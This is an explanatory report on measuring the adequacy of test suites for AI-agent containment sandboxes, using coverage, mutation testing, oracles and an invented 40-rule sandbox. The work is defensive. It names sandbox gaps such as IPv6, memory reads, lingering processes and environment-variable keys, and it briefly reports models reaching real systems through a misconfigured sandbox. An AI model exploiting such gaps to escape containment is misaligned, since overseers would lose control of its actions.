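# How to Tell Whether a Test Suite for Agent Containment Is Adequate

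## What a containment test suite is and what adequacy means

A containment test suite is a set of tests that check whether a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an AI agent works, blocks the actions it should. Developers and evaluators run these tests before they trust a sandbox with an agent, and they usually treat a full set of passes as evidence that the sandbox will contain the agent. Whether a suite passes is separate from its adequacy, the software-testing term for how well it detects faults. If somebody weakened the sandbox, an adequate suite would start to fail. Software engineers have studied adequacy since the 1970s, almost always for ordinary programs, and their definitions need only small changes to apply to sandboxes.

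### Agents, sandboxes and safeguards

An AI agent is a language model with tools, so its output can run a command, change a file or send a request over a network. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026), which proposes a security architecture for agents, distinguishes chatbots, which produce content, from agents, which produce actions. When a chatbot fails badly, it produces harmful or misleading text, but a bad failure by an agent can result in stolen passwords or destroyed files.

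A model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command", which another program executes. In Inspect, a widely used open-source framework for evaluating AI models, that program sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The model also runs outside the sandbox, and only the effects of its tool calls happen inside. Testers can therefore use a short script to issue the same commands an agent would, without running a model.

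This report uses "sandbox" in the computer security sense, to mean an isolated environment that limits the files, networks, programs and credentials an agent can reach. As Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes*, a sandbox in computer security restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources, but AI researchers also use the word for simulators and for supervised trials of a product.

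A safeguard is a single sandbox mechanism that blocks actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the limits that each component of an agent should run under: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, controlled environment variables (settings that a program inherits at startup, which often hold secrets), and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. In practice, safeguards fall into about five groups.

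Network safeguards block connections to any address that is not on an allow list. File safeguards stop the agent from reading or writing outside its workspace. Process safeguards keep programs inside the sandbox from seeing or interfering with programs outside it. On Linux, namespaces do this by giving a group of programs its own view of processes, users and network connections. Credential safeguards keep the agent from obtaining passwords and access keys. Tool-call safeguards block particular tools, or particular uses of a tool, before anything executes. The UK AI Security Institute sorts isolation into the broader categories of tooling, host and network, with files and processes roughly under "host".

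A safeguard usually blocks many different things, and one part of it can fail while the rest works. If a network filter has a dozen rules, an administrator who breaks one of them leaves eleven intact. The unit to count is therefore the refusal point rather than the whole safeguard. A refusal point is one rule or line at which a safeguard blocks one class of action.

### What a containment test does

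A containment test attempts a forbidden action and passes if the sandbox blocks it. The simplest kind, a scripted probe, performs one fixed action without an AI model. Fokou describes a small published set of these probes. Each time the system launches, before any user or model does anything, the agent's process tries to write a file on the host machine, read a known file there, connect to an unauthorised network address and access the trusted process that executes the agent's actions. If any of these four attempts succeeds, the system does not start.

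Running the probes at every launch is a strength, since a sandbox can change from day to day. But four probes cover very little. They test only one of the network addresses that the sandbox should block, so the system would still start if the filter wrongly allowed another.

The other kind of test is an agent run, in which an AI agent works in the sandbox and a person or program checks its actions for breaches. Some agent runs are control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even if the agent tries to get round them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to run an exercise of this sort before their main evaluations, with internet access off, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

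Every test also needs an oracle, which is whatever determines whether the result counts as a pass. For a scripted probe, the oracle can be a single line of code that records a pass when a connection attempt returns an error. For an agent run, it may be a person reading logs, a program searching them, or another model.

It is easy to treat the oracle as a detail of the test, and much of the older theory did. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, made it a component in its own right. They write o(t, p) for "the oracle passes program p on test t", and corr_t(t, p, s) for "p really does meet specification s when test t runs". Two properties follow:

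- An oracle is complete if corr_t(t, p, s) implies o(t, p). Correct behaviour always passes, so there are no false alarms.
- An oracle is sound if o(t, p) implies corr_t(t, p, s). A pass always means correct behaviour, at least on that test.

In sandbox testing, soundness is the oracle property that protects people, because a sound oracle never passes a test in which something forbidden happened. Staats and colleagues say that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because an oracle often checks only some of the outputs and misses errors in the others. They also found a flaw in the framework they were extending, which required only that correct programs pass. An oracle that passes every test meets that requirement. With such an oracle, sixty containment tests would all pass on any sandbox, even one with every safeguard switched off.

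### Secure, passing and adequate

When a suite comes back with no failures, three questions tend to run together:

- Is the sandbox secure?
- Does the suite pass?
- Would the suite fail if the sandbox were weaker?

Notation helps distinguish a secure sandbox from a passing test suite. Let p be the sandbox, s the true specification of what it must refuse, and T the suite. The sandbox is secure if p meets s in every respect, which Staats and colleagues write as corr(p, s), and they note that its value is generally unknown. The suite passes if o(t, p) holds for every test t in T, which anyone can check by running it.

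Adequacy concerns whether the suite would fail on a weaker sandbox, so assessing it requires a weakened copy p′ of the sandbox p. The suite detects the weakening if it contains a test t for which o(t, p) is true and o(t, p′) is false. You can check this by building p′ and running the tests on both sandboxes, without knowing whether p is secure. A copy with one deliberate weakening is called a mutant, and a test that fails because of the weakening is said to kill the mutant.

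A test suite can give the wrong result for a sandbox, or the right result without good evidence. A sandbox with a hole in its network filter will pass a suite that only tests files. A secure sandbox can fail a suite whose oracle mistakes a harmless log entry for a breach. A secure sandbox can also pass a suite that would have passed any sandbox, in which case the people running it are right that the sandbox is secure but the suite gives them no grounds for believing so.

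Suppose a suite is adequate for a list of mutants, meaning that it fails on every one. If the same suite passes on the real sandbox, and its tests give the same result each time, then the real sandbox is not equivalent to any mutant on the list, and the pass rules out those weaknesses. If nobody had run the suite on the mutants, the same pass would be compatible with any of them. The pass does not rule out weaknesses missing from the list, including any that nobody thought of.

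In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to real computer systems because a misconfigured third-party environment left internet access open. It now asks evaluators to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. This check is useful only if it fails when the configuration is wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence". In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors, which seems to contradict Dijkstra's claim.

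The theorem depends on the test criterion, which is the rule for what counts as a thorough set of tests. The 1997 survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, defines the two properties the criterion needs. It is reliable if a program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal the error. If a program passes one test set that satisfies a criterion with both properties, then by reliability it passes every other such set, so none of them reveals an error. By validity, at least one of them would have revealed any error that existed, so the program has no errors.

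It is hard for a criterion to be both valid and reliable. Suppose a network filter wrongly admits one address, and the criterion requires at least one test per safeguard. A suite that probes the bad address fails, while a suite that probes a different address passes. Both satisfy the criterion, so it is valid for this fault but unreliable. If the criterion is tightened so that every suite must probe only one fixed address, which the filter correctly refuses, then all suites agree but none can find the fault, so the criterion is reliable but no longer valid for this fault.

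Zhu and colleagues report that this pattern holds generally. For any given piece of software, they write, a criterion always has at least one of the two properties, so having one is no achievement. They credit William Howden with the more damaging 1976 result that no computable criterion has both. Goodenough and Gerhart had already said that the practical value of their theorem depends on being able to show that a test is reliable. After Howden, researchers mostly gave up on finding the ideal criterion and looked for usable approximations.

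The approximations take two mathematical forms. A criterion used as a stopping rule is a function C(p, s, t) that returns true when testers may stop and false otherwise. In the survey's notation, p is a program, s is a specification and t is a whole test set. A criterion used as a measurement takes the same inputs but returns a number between 0 and 1. Choosing a threshold turns any measurement into a stopping rule.

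Two of these measurements matter most for sandboxes. Coverage is the share of a listed set of items that the tests reach. For ordinary programs the items are often statements of code, and for a sandbox the natural items are refusal points. For example, tests that reach 9 of a filter's 12 rules have a coverage of 0.75. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants, not counting any that the testers exclude for a stated reason. The usual reason is that a mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it.

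Neither number measures correctness. Zhu and colleagues say explicitly that measuring adequacy does not depend on whether the program's outputs were right. A suite that reaches every refusal point of a sandbox has complete coverage even if half of its tests fail, and those failures show that the sandbox should not be used. In their survey, they also concede that the exact relationship between a criterion and the correctness of software that passes "remains unclear". A high score is evidence about the tests. It makes a pass more informative, but how much more depends on which items or mutants were listed.

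Coverage also fails to detect a weak oracle, since a suite can have full coverage with an oracle that passes everything. That suite's mutation score would be zero, because a mutant is killed only when a test fails. Staats and colleagues likewise say that mutation testing assesses a test set and an oracle together.

Singh and colleagues similarly caution that a sandbox result supports a claim only for the scenarios that were run, and only under stated assumptions. They name over-claiming from such bounded evidence as one of two recurring failures. Their main subject is the AI system inside the sandbox, and one of their listed assumptions is containment, meaning that the apparatus limits the harm possible during the experiment. A containment suite tests that assumption by examining the sandbox itself, and the same caution applies to its results.

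### Four conditions for noticing a fault

The standard explanation among testing researchers for why a suite misses a weakness breaks detection into steps. It starts by distinguishing faults, errors and failures. *Revisiting the RIPR Model*, a set of university course slides by Johnson-Matthews, defines a fault as a static defect in the software, an error as an incorrect internal state that the fault produces, and a failure as incorrect behaviour visible from outside. In a sandbox, the fault might be a bad filter rule, the error a decision to allow a connection, and the failure a message arriving somewhere it should never have gone.

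The older form of the model required the test to reach the fault, the fault to make the program's state incorrect, and the incorrect state to spread to the output. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits Nan Li and Jeff Offutt with adding a fourth condition, revealability, because in an automated test the oracle still has to expose the failure. Paul Ammann and Offutt use the same four conditions. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that a test can pass even when most of the program's final state is wrong, if the oracle checks only the part that is right.

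A single network request can show all four. Suppose a filter should block every outside address except the one for the model's own interface, but an administrator has loosened one rule by mistake, so the filter now allows a range of other addresses. A scripted probe inside the sandbox sends a web request to a test server that the team runs outside it. The test passes only if the filter blocks the request.

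Reachability requires the request to reach the loosened rule. If the sandbox lacks the program that the probe uses for web requests, the attempt fails immediately with an error, and the probe records a refusal even though the filter never handled the request. The next step of the work addresses this condition by listing the refusal points and measuring which ones the tests reach.

Infection requires the loosened rule to wrongly allow this particular request when a sound rule would refuse it. If the test server's address lies outside the block of addresses that the administrator let through, both rules refuse the request, the probe passes, and a coverage measurement still counts the rule as reached. Testers can find such gaps by deliberately weakening the safeguards one at a time and counting how many of these changes make a test fail.

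Propagation requires the wrong decision to have a wrong effect. If a second firewall, on the host machine, drops a request that the filter let through, nothing leaves the sandbox. This is masking, where a weakening goes unnoticed because another safeguard blocks the same action. The sandbox held, so the test is arguably right to pass, but the owners have one layer fewer than they believe. The work on redundant safeguards is meant to detect this.

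Revealability requires the oracle to check the part that went wrong. For example, a request may reach the test server while a separate rule blocks the reply, so the probe times out and reports an error. An oracle that counts every error as a refusal records a pass, even though the server's log shows that the request got out. To check that every test can fail, the team runs a positive control, repeating the test with the safeguard off to confirm that the action succeeds and the test fails. In this example, the probe would still time out with the outgoing rule off and the test would still pass, which shows that the oracle can't detect the escaped request.

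A test must meet all four conditions to catch the fault, and it will pass if it misses any one of them. The literature does not always require all four to count a mutant as killed. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) distinguishes weak mutation testing, which requires only reachability and infection, from strong mutation testing, which also requires propagation. For containment, the useful standard is to require all four, so a mutant counts as killed only if some test fails because of the weakening, and otherwise it survives.

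In *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017), Li and Offutt compared two baselines with ten oracle strategies that differ in how much of the program's state they check and how often. Checking only for runtime exceptions, roughly whether the program crashed, was not effective at revealing failures. Checking part of the state revealed nearly as many failures as checking all of it. The study used ordinary programs with tests derived from models of their behaviour, so the results may not fully apply to agent containment. The nearest containment equivalent of checking only for exceptions would be counting an agent run as clean because no alarm went off, and the study gives a reason to distrust that. It also suggests that an oracle may not need to inspect the whole machine, provided it checks the right part.

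### An invented sandbox

The later steps need numbers, and an invented sandbox will supply them. It does not describe any real system. Its safeguards have 40 refusal points between them:

| Safeguard group | Refusal points | Example of an action to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 14 | Connecting to an address that is not on the allow list |
| Files | 10 | Writing outside the agent's workspace |
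| Processes | 8 | Interfering with a program outside the sandbox |
| Credentials | 4 | Reading an access key that belongs to the host |
| Tool calls | 4 | Using a tool that the task does not permit |
| Total | 40 | |

The team that runs this invented sandbox has a suite of 60 tests, and all 60 pass. Of these, 45 are scripted probes that attempt something forbidden and pass if the sandbox refuses it. Another 5 check permitted actions, such as saving a file in the agent's own workspace, because a sandbox in which nothing works would also pass all 45 probes. The remaining 10 are agent runs, in which the team found no breach.

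The team's 45 probes are enough to test each of the 40 refusal points separately, but some points may have no probe. Ten of the probes might be attempts on the same network rule, written by different people in different months, and the total would still be 60 passes out of 60.

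## Listing what the sandbox must refuse and measuring which refusals the tests reach

The invented sandbox has 40 refusal points by assumption. In a real sandbox, somebody has to find and count them, and every later figure depends on that count. If a team leaves an untested refusal point off its list, the reported coverage will be higher than the true coverage.

### Three starting points

A team can use the written policy, the configuration, or the ways an agent can act to list what the sandbox must refuse, but each of these sources leaves something out.

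The written policy sets out what the agent must not do, such as contacting any outside address except the model's own interface. Of the three, only the policy records what people intended, so it is the best place to discover that a rule is missing. Suppose an administrator forgot to add the rule that protects the host's access keys. A list compiled from the configuration will not contain that rule, so the tests can reach 100% of the list while the keys are unprotected. But policies are coarse, and one sentence about network access may turn into a dozen filter rules. Policies also omit any refusal that nobody thought to write. And a case that a policy covers may not be testable at every enforcement point. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in one agent-governance system, the tests could not send 77% of the cases through one of the four points.

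The configuration consists of the rules, permissions and settings that the machines read. A script can count them, which makes this the easiest list to compile, but the rules in the files can differ a great deal from the rules in effect. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Test Coverage for Network Configurations*, measured the difference on Internet2, a research network that spans the United States. Their tool, NetCov, reports which configuration lines a set of network tests exercises. Most tests check a result, such as whether a router has a route to some destination, so NetCov works backwards from the result to every line that contributed to it, including lines on other routers.

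An existing suite of three tests exercised 26% of the roughly 65,000 lines of Internet2's configuration that were in scope. The researchers wrote three more tests to fill gaps they found with NetCov, which raised coverage to 43%. One easily overlooked gap was in a shared policy that rejected five classes of bad route, only one of which the original suite tested.

Xu and colleagues also found that 27.9% of the lines were dead, meaning that nothing used them. They included groups with no members and policies that applied to nobody. The researchers then imagined a test that inspects every forwarding rule in effect. It would have complete coverage of the rules in effect, yet it would exercise only 41% of the configuration. The other 59% included the dead lines, along with lines that act only in particular circumstances, such as after a failure or when a neighbouring network announces a certain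 route. (They had no access to Internet2's live routing data and simulated it from public records, so the exact percentages are approximate.)

A sandbox may also have rules that apply only in certain conditions, such as when two agents share a machine or when the usual network proxy is down. A snapshot of the rules in effect on an ordinary day would omit these, while a count of the rules in the configuration files would include them along with any dead rules. The files are the safer starting point. The team can then mark the dead rules and either delete them or test them in case somebody later uses one.

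The third starting point is the agent. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. An agent's tool can run inside the agent's own program, launch a separate program, open a network connection, call a tool on another server, or hand the work to another agent. A runtime control, software that checks an agent's actions as they happen, can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. The paper therefore works out, for eight arrangements of controls, which paths each one checks.

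A gateway in front of remote tool servers checks one of the 15 paths, and the permission system inside the agent's own program checks five. A control in the operating-system kernel, which handles programs' access to files and networks, could check 13. Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so combining several of those controls still leaves those five unchecked. A team that compiled its list from the gateway's rules alone could test every rule and never notice the other 14 paths.

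The guardscope tool uses a fixed checklist to predict a control's paths from its source code, then tests the predictions. It replays 15 set actions without an AI model and compares the control's own records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues report that, for the kinds of action they tried, the outcomes matched their analysis, with one shortfall. The kernel-level product they tested checked only 7 of the 15 actions because it was not attached to all the places in the kernel that were available to it, so a control's position sets only an upper limit on what it checks.

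The 15 actions used only 4 of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 rest on analysis. The researchers developed the list of paths through discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. A path also counts as checked if it crosses any control, regardless of how many rules that control has or whether its decisions are correct.

### One row for each refusal

The remedy is to combine all three sources in one inventory, with a row for each refusal point. Each row records the policy sentence that requires the refusal, the configured rule that enforces it, the action paths on which it must hold, and the tests that trigger it.

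The blanks show problems before anyone runs a test. A policy sentence with no rule beside it means a safeguard is missing, and the team should add it before measuring anything. A rule with no policy sentence is either dead or comes from a decision nobody wrote down. An action path with no rule lets the agent act unchecked.

The team also has to decide how finely to divide the rows, which can greatly change the result. Before NetCov, several of the same researchers built Yardstick, which measures how much of a network's forwarding behaviour a test suite exercises. *Test Coverage Metrics for the Network* (Xu, Beckett and colleagues, 2021) describes Yardstick's first month on a regional Microsoft Azure network that connects hundreds of thousands of machines. The existing test suite covered nearly all of the routers but almost none of the forwarding rules.

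Both figures were correct. The suite checked the default route (the rule for any address that no other rule matches) on almost every router but ignored most of the thousands of more specific rules. When the researchers weighted each rule by the number of addresses it handles, coverage was high again, because the default route handles most addresses. That weighting suits a network whose main job is to deliver traffic, but it is a poor fit for containment, where a rule that protects a single address may matter most.

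In the invented sandbox, counting by safeguard group would give 5 out of 5, because the probes reach at least one refusal point in each group. Counting individual refusal points is closer to counting forwarding rules, and it shows gaps that the group count misses.

For finer detail, a row could stand for a whole route through several rules in succession, but then it is hard to know how many rows there should be. Xu and colleagues point out that ten tested routes could be all the routes in a network or 1% of them. Measuring route coverage also takes much longer. Yardstick measured rule coverage on a simulated network of 9,680 routers in under 90 seconds, but route coverage took 45 minutes on a network of 2,880 and exceeded the one-hour limit on larger ones.

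The team should settle the list before it sees the score. Otherwise it can improve the score by merging an untested row with a tested one.

### Recording which refusals happen

To measure coverage, the team needs to know which refusal point stopped each probe. The error a probe receives usually doesn't show this, since "permission denied" looks much the same whichever rule was responsible. The most direct method is to give every refusal point an identifier and have it write that identifier to a log outside the sandbox each time it refuses something. If the network filter refuses a probe aimed at a file rule, the probe counts towards the network rule. If no identifier appears in the log, the probe doesn't count towards coverage, even if the test passed.

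This can take little work. Yardstick's developers changed only seven lines of Azure's testing tool to make it report what it was testing. It is harder with safeguards built into an operating system, because many of them block actions without reporting which rule applied. The team then has to infer the rule from the action and the error, or add a sensor. A second record is useful in any case, because a safeguard's log comes from the component under test. The guardscope experiments checked each control's records against the kernel sensor. When a control reported a denial, they confirmed that the action had left no trace in the kernel.

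### How much to demand of each row

Coverage criteria differ in what they demand before an item counts as covered, and stricter ones call for more tests.

Line coverage, the most familiar criterion in ordinary programming, requires the tests to execute every line of a safeguard's code. It is easy to measure if the team wrote the safeguard and can instrument it, and harder if the safeguard is a commercial firewall or part of an operating system. It works poorly for sandboxes because most safeguards read their rules as data. A filter with 14 rules may run the same few lines of code for each rule, so one refused request and one allowed request could execute nearly all of the code and leave 13 rules untested.

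For this reason, researchers who study access control measure coverage of the policy instead. *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies* (Martin, Xie and Yu, 2006) defines coverage measures for policies written in XACML, a standard language for rules about who may do what. A separate program, the policy decision point, reads the rules and answers requests. Testers usually sent it some typical requests and checked the answers, often unsystematically, and the coverage measures were meant to make this more methodical. *Systematic structural testing of firewall policies* (Hwang, Xie and colleagues, 2008) does the same for firewalls, with separate criteria for rules, predicates and clauses.

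Rule coverage requires at least one test that triggers each rule, so the invented sandbox would need at least 40 probes. Finding a request that triggers a given rule can be difficult because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. A request that fits rule 9 may never reach it because rule 3 also fits. Hwang and colleagues built three generators of test packets to deal with this. The first picks packets at random, the second solves for the conditions of a single rule, and the third also takes the other rules into account. If even the third finds no packet for a rule, earlier rules may cover it entirely, in which case the rule has no effect.

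A predicate is the whole condition of a rule, and predicate coverage requires tests in which it is true and tests in which it is false. For a refusal point, this means testing one action the rule should refuse and a similar one it should allow, which brings the total for the invented sandbox to 80 outcomes. If the permitted action succeeds, a broken network connection is a less likely explanation for the refusal.

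The parts of a condition are called clauses. For example, a rule might refuse a request if it leaves the sandbox, uses a certain protocol and carries a file. Clause coverage requires each of these three clauses to be true in some test and false in another. Two tests are enough if all three clauses are true in one and false in the other. Testing every combination takes 2³ = 8 tests. The MC/DC criterion, from aviation software, lies in between and requires tests to show that each clause can change the outcome by itself.

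The loosened filter in the earlier example went unnoticed because of which address the probe tried within the rule's range, and none of these criteria governs that choice. Yardstick defines the coverage of a rule r as |T[r]| / |M[r]|, where M[r] is the set of packets that the rule handles and T[r] is the set that the tests have tried. If a rule blocks 256 addresses and we count only the address, a single probe covers 1/256 of the rule, or about 0.4%. A tool that analyses the rule mathematically can cover all 256 addresses at once, but live probes have to sample.

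Boundary testing is a way of choosing the sample. For a range from a to b, the tester tries a and b, which the rule should refuse, and a − 1 and b + 1, which it should not. (If another rule should refuse those two, the log must record which rule refused them.) These four tests detect the common mistake of setting an edge one place too high or too low, but they will not detect values in the middle of the range that the rule fails to refuse.

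Some boundaries that tests should cover do not appear in the policy. Shaw generated 1,360 test cases with unusual values, such as extreme numbers and odd spellings of addresses, for a policy that capped one argument at 100. These cases showed that one enforcement point failed to consult the policy when the number was extremely large, a defect the hand-written cases had missed. A tester who looked only at the policy would have tried 100 and 101 and missed the defect too, because the limit was enforced correctly at both values.

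Covering combinations takes more tests than any other requirement. One family of Shaw's cases crossed 4 network policies with 30 ways of writing an address and 6 file paths, which makes 720 cases. The sandbox's own settings also combine. Ten on/off settings give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, and a team would have to run the whole suite in each of them. A common compromise is pairwise testing, which requires every pair of values from different settings to occur together at least once. For ten on/off settings, six well-chosen configurations are enough, but they may still miss a weakness that appears only when three particular settings coincide.

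A reasonable order is to start with one probe for every refusal point, then add tests of permitted actions, then boundary values for rules with ranges. Pairwise testing is worth the effort for settings that operators change in practice.

### Why high coverage is weak evidence

The best-known evidence against setting a target for coverage comes from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They studied five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each program, they randomly drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests from the existing tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, as far as the supply of tests allowed, which made 31,000 suites in total. They measured three kinds of coverage for every suite, along with its effectiveness, the share of the program's mutants that it killed.

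Coverage had a low to moderate correlation with effectiveness when the researchers compared only suites of equal size. The correlation was stronger when suite size varied. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation), was between 0.79 and 0.95 across the five programs. But larger suites cover more code and also kill more mutants, so size alone might explain that agreement. With size held equal, τ for Joda Time, a date library, fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the kind of coverage.

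They also counted kills as a share of only the mutants in code the suite had run. This measure is closer to the question about sandboxes, because it shows how well tests check what they reach. With suite size fixed, the measure's correlation with coverage was generally low. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than simple line counting.

Reid Holmes later joined the study's critics as a co-author of Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020). *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* argues against holding suite size fixed, because developers write tests to exercise something rather than to reach a particular number. Since size and coverage rise together, fixing one is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection. The paper also cites a study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and others, from the same year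 as Inozemtseva and Holmes's, which found that coverage strongly predicted effectiveness and that adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment, using 231 real faults from past versions of Java programs. They built suites one test at a time, accepting a test only if it added coverage, and compared them with random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Until they reached full coverage, they did at least as well as suites chosen to kill mutants. After that point, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, although there were still mutants left to kill.

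These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Coverage helps testers decide which test to write next, but it is a poor measure of how good a finished suite is. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using it to find under-tested parts of a program and object to using it as a target.

After Yardstick showed engineers the gaps in the Azure test suite, they added two new kinds of test. Xu and colleagues report that these improved coverage by 89% for forwarding rules and 17% for interfaces. During the study, however, the new tests found no fault that the old default-route check had missed. The researchers reasonably reply that future faults may be less obvious. A tool can identify an untested rule, but someone still has to decide what the correct behavior is. The engineers could not close a third gap, in routes learned from outside the region, because nobody had specified which routes to expect.

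The details of the Java results may not carry over to sandboxes, but the basic asymmetry does. Low coverage proves that the test suite has a gap, because a test cannot detect a weakening it never reaches, while high coverage proves very little, because reaching the refusal point is only the first of the four conditions for detecting a fault.

### The invented suite: 34 of 40

The team that runs the invented sandbox gives each refusal point an identifier and runs its 45 scripted probes. It leaves the ten agent runs out of the count because an agent may try different things each time. The log records refusals at 34 of the 40 points, so coverage is 85%.

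| Safeguard group | Refusal points | Triggered | Coverage | Not triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 14 | 12 | 86% | Connections that use the newer address format, IPv6; connections to a neighbouring sandbox |
| Files | 10 | 9 | 90% | Changing the permissions of a protected file |
| Processes | 8 | 6 | 75% | Reading another program's memory; leaving a program running after the task ends |
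| Credentials | 4 | 3 | 75% | Reading a key from an environment variable |
| Tool calls | 4 | 4 | 100% | None |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 85% | |

The six gaps have different causes. Whoever wrote the network probes worked from the written policy, which does not mention IPv6. The rule about neighbouring sandboxes applies only when two agents share a machine, and the team always tests one agent at a time. Nobody wrote a probe for programs that keep running after their task ends. The only probe for that kind of key checks a file.

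The other two gaps are more awkward, because the suite has probes for them and both probes pass. A different file rule acts first and refuses the permissions probe. The memory probe depends on a program the sandbox does not have, so its attempt fails before it reaches any safeguard.

The log also shows that ten of the 45 probes trigger the same network rule, one triggers nothing, and the remaining 34 trigger 33 other points. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to keep all ten duplicates, even though deleting nine would leave coverage at 85%. When they cut suites down to the tests needed for full coverage, the suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect faults. The ten probes may use different addresses, and one of them may fall in a range that somebody later opens by mistake.

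The same suite would score much lower if the team counted both outcomes of each refusal point, refusing and permitting. Suppose each of its five permitted-action tests exercises the permitting side of a different refusal point. The suite then covers 34 + 5 = 39 of 80 outcomes, or 49%.

Suppose somebody weakens the 40 refusal points one at a time. The probes never trigger six of them, so they can detect at most 34 of the weakenings, and they might detect far fewer. If every probe treated any error as a refusal, or tried only addresses that the weakened rules still blocked, the probes could detect almost none of the weakenings, and coverage would still be 85%.

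## Checking that every test is able to fail

A containment test checks that a forbidden action has no effect, so it usually passes when the test itself is broken. For example, a probe that tries to open a connection may get an error because the network filter blocked it, but it will also get one if the network is down, a program is missing, the address is mistyped or the script crashes on its first line. If the probe counts any error as a block, it will record a working safeguard in all of these cases. A broken test of an ordinary program usually fails instead. If a test checks that a sorting function returns five numbers in order and the function never runs, the test fails because there are no numbers.

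In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) calls it a vacuous pass when a check reports success without examining what it was supposed to examine. Hill had written a verifier, a program that compares published results with the evidence files behind them. An outside engineer submitted false results with an empty evidence file. The verifier accepted the results because it found no figure in the file that contradicted them.

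Hill's tests of the verifier went wrong in the same way. A script reported that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered sets of results, although the verifier had never started. The script counted any nonzero exit code as a refusal, and every run had ended with code 127, which a Unix shell returns when it cannot find a command. Months later, a wrong path again kept the verifier from starting in all 16 runs. Hill noticed because the script also ran the verifier on a valid set, which it should have accepted, and that run failed too.

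The five permitted-action tests in the invented suite serve the same purpose as Hill's valid set, but they would not catch a mistyped address in an individual probe, so each probe needs its own control.

### Vacuous passes in other fields

Engineers who verify chip designs have a formal account of the problem. They use a model checker, a program that checks whether a logical formula holds in every possible run of a design. A typical formula states that if a request arrives, an acknowledgement eventually follows. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a design in which no request can ever arrive satisfies the formula trivially. Beer and colleagues, whom Hill quotes, reported from IBM that in the first verification runs "typically 20% of formulas are found to be trivially valid", and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its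 environment. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which engineers do not regard every trivially valid formula as a problem.

A containment test checks that if something in the sandbox attempts a particular action, the sandbox refuses it. When nothing attempts the action, that statement is true of any sandbox, including one with no safeguards.

In ordinary software, a common reason a test cannot fail is that an assertion, the line that compares a result with the expected one, never runs. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2019) examined 19,905 tests from mature projects written in the programming language Pharo and found that 294 of them, about 1.5%, passed with assertions that never ran. Some had gone unnoticed for at least five years.

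The group's earlier paper, *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018), examines one of these tests. The test wrote a list into a text buffer, split the text at the commas and looped over the pieces to check each one. Its programmer had misunderstood how the buffer worked, so the text stayed empty. The loop had nothing to go through, so no assertion ran and the test passed. Somebody reported the mistake in February 2013, somebody else closed the report without changing anything, and the test was still there at the end of 2017.

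A containment test that loops over a log of outgoing connections and checks that each one was permitted will pass when logging is off, because the log is empty. Delplanque and colleagues consider such a test worse than no test, because coverage tools count the code as exercised. Without the test, the coverage report would show a gap.

The fault also occurs outside Pharo. *RTj* (2019) describes a tool that found 427 rotten tests in 26 Java projects, and Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues (2021), in *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*, found real bugs that rotten tests had hidden. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for containment tests, but it is probably higher than 1.5%, because a broken containment test passes by default.

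Other tests do run their assertions but check too little. Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, proposed a way to measure this. Their tool traces backwards through the run from each assertion to find every statement that influenced the checked value. Checked coverage is the number of statements found this way, divided by the number that could influence a result. In one Java project, the tests ran 83% of a parser's statements, but no assertion checked the parser's output, so its checked coverage was 0%. Adding one line to assert that the parser returned something at all would raise the figure to 65%. That jump also shows a weakness of the measure, which counts the statements an assertion depends on but doesn't account for how demanding the assertion is.

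They also deleted every assertion from the test suites of seven Java projects. The stripped suites still detected 54% of the mutants that the originals had detected, mostly because the altered programs crashed. Crashes reveal far fewer faults in containment code, because a filter that loses a rule usually keeps running and lets through the requests that the rule would have blocked.

Checked coverage also has a gap in the area most important to containment tests. Many tests pass if the program throws an exception, which signals that it has refused or failed to do something, without checking anything about that exception. Schuler and Zeller found that their measure missed these tests, and suggested adding an assertion about the exception itself. For a probe, that means checking which error came back or, better, which refusal point produced it.

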